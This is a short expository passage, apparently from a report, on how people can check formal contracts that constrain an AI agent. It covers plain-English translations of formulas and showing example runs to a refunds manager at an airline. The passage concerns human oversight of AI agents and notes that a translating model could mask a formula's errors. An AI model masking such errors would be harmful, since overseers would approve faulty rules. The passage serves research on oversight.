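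That English was a fairly literal version of the symbols. A language model could write something more natural, but it might also hide a mistake by writing what the author probably meant. If a formula lacks its "always", for example, the model could easily put it back. The translating model should therefore see only the formula and the definitions of its terms, not the policy or the original request. Weng and colleagues took the same precaution when they kept the code away from the model that derived their expected contracts.

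Showing example runs to the approver may work better than any translation. In the symposium survey, people were wrong 8% of the time when they judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula, compared with 20% when they described a formula in words. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing examples alongside the rules, or asking people to choose between several sets of rules instead of approving one.

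For the airline, a program could look for runs that the contract accepts but a slightly stricter version would reject. Without reading a formula, a refunds manager could then decide whether each run is acceptable. The manager would probably object at once to a run in which the agent upgrades a ticket and then cancels it, even though the rule that permits it looks reasonable when read on its own. The manager's answers would also supply the labelled runs that the tests need. None of these experiments involved contracts for AI agents, so nobody yet knows how many errors a manager would find this way.
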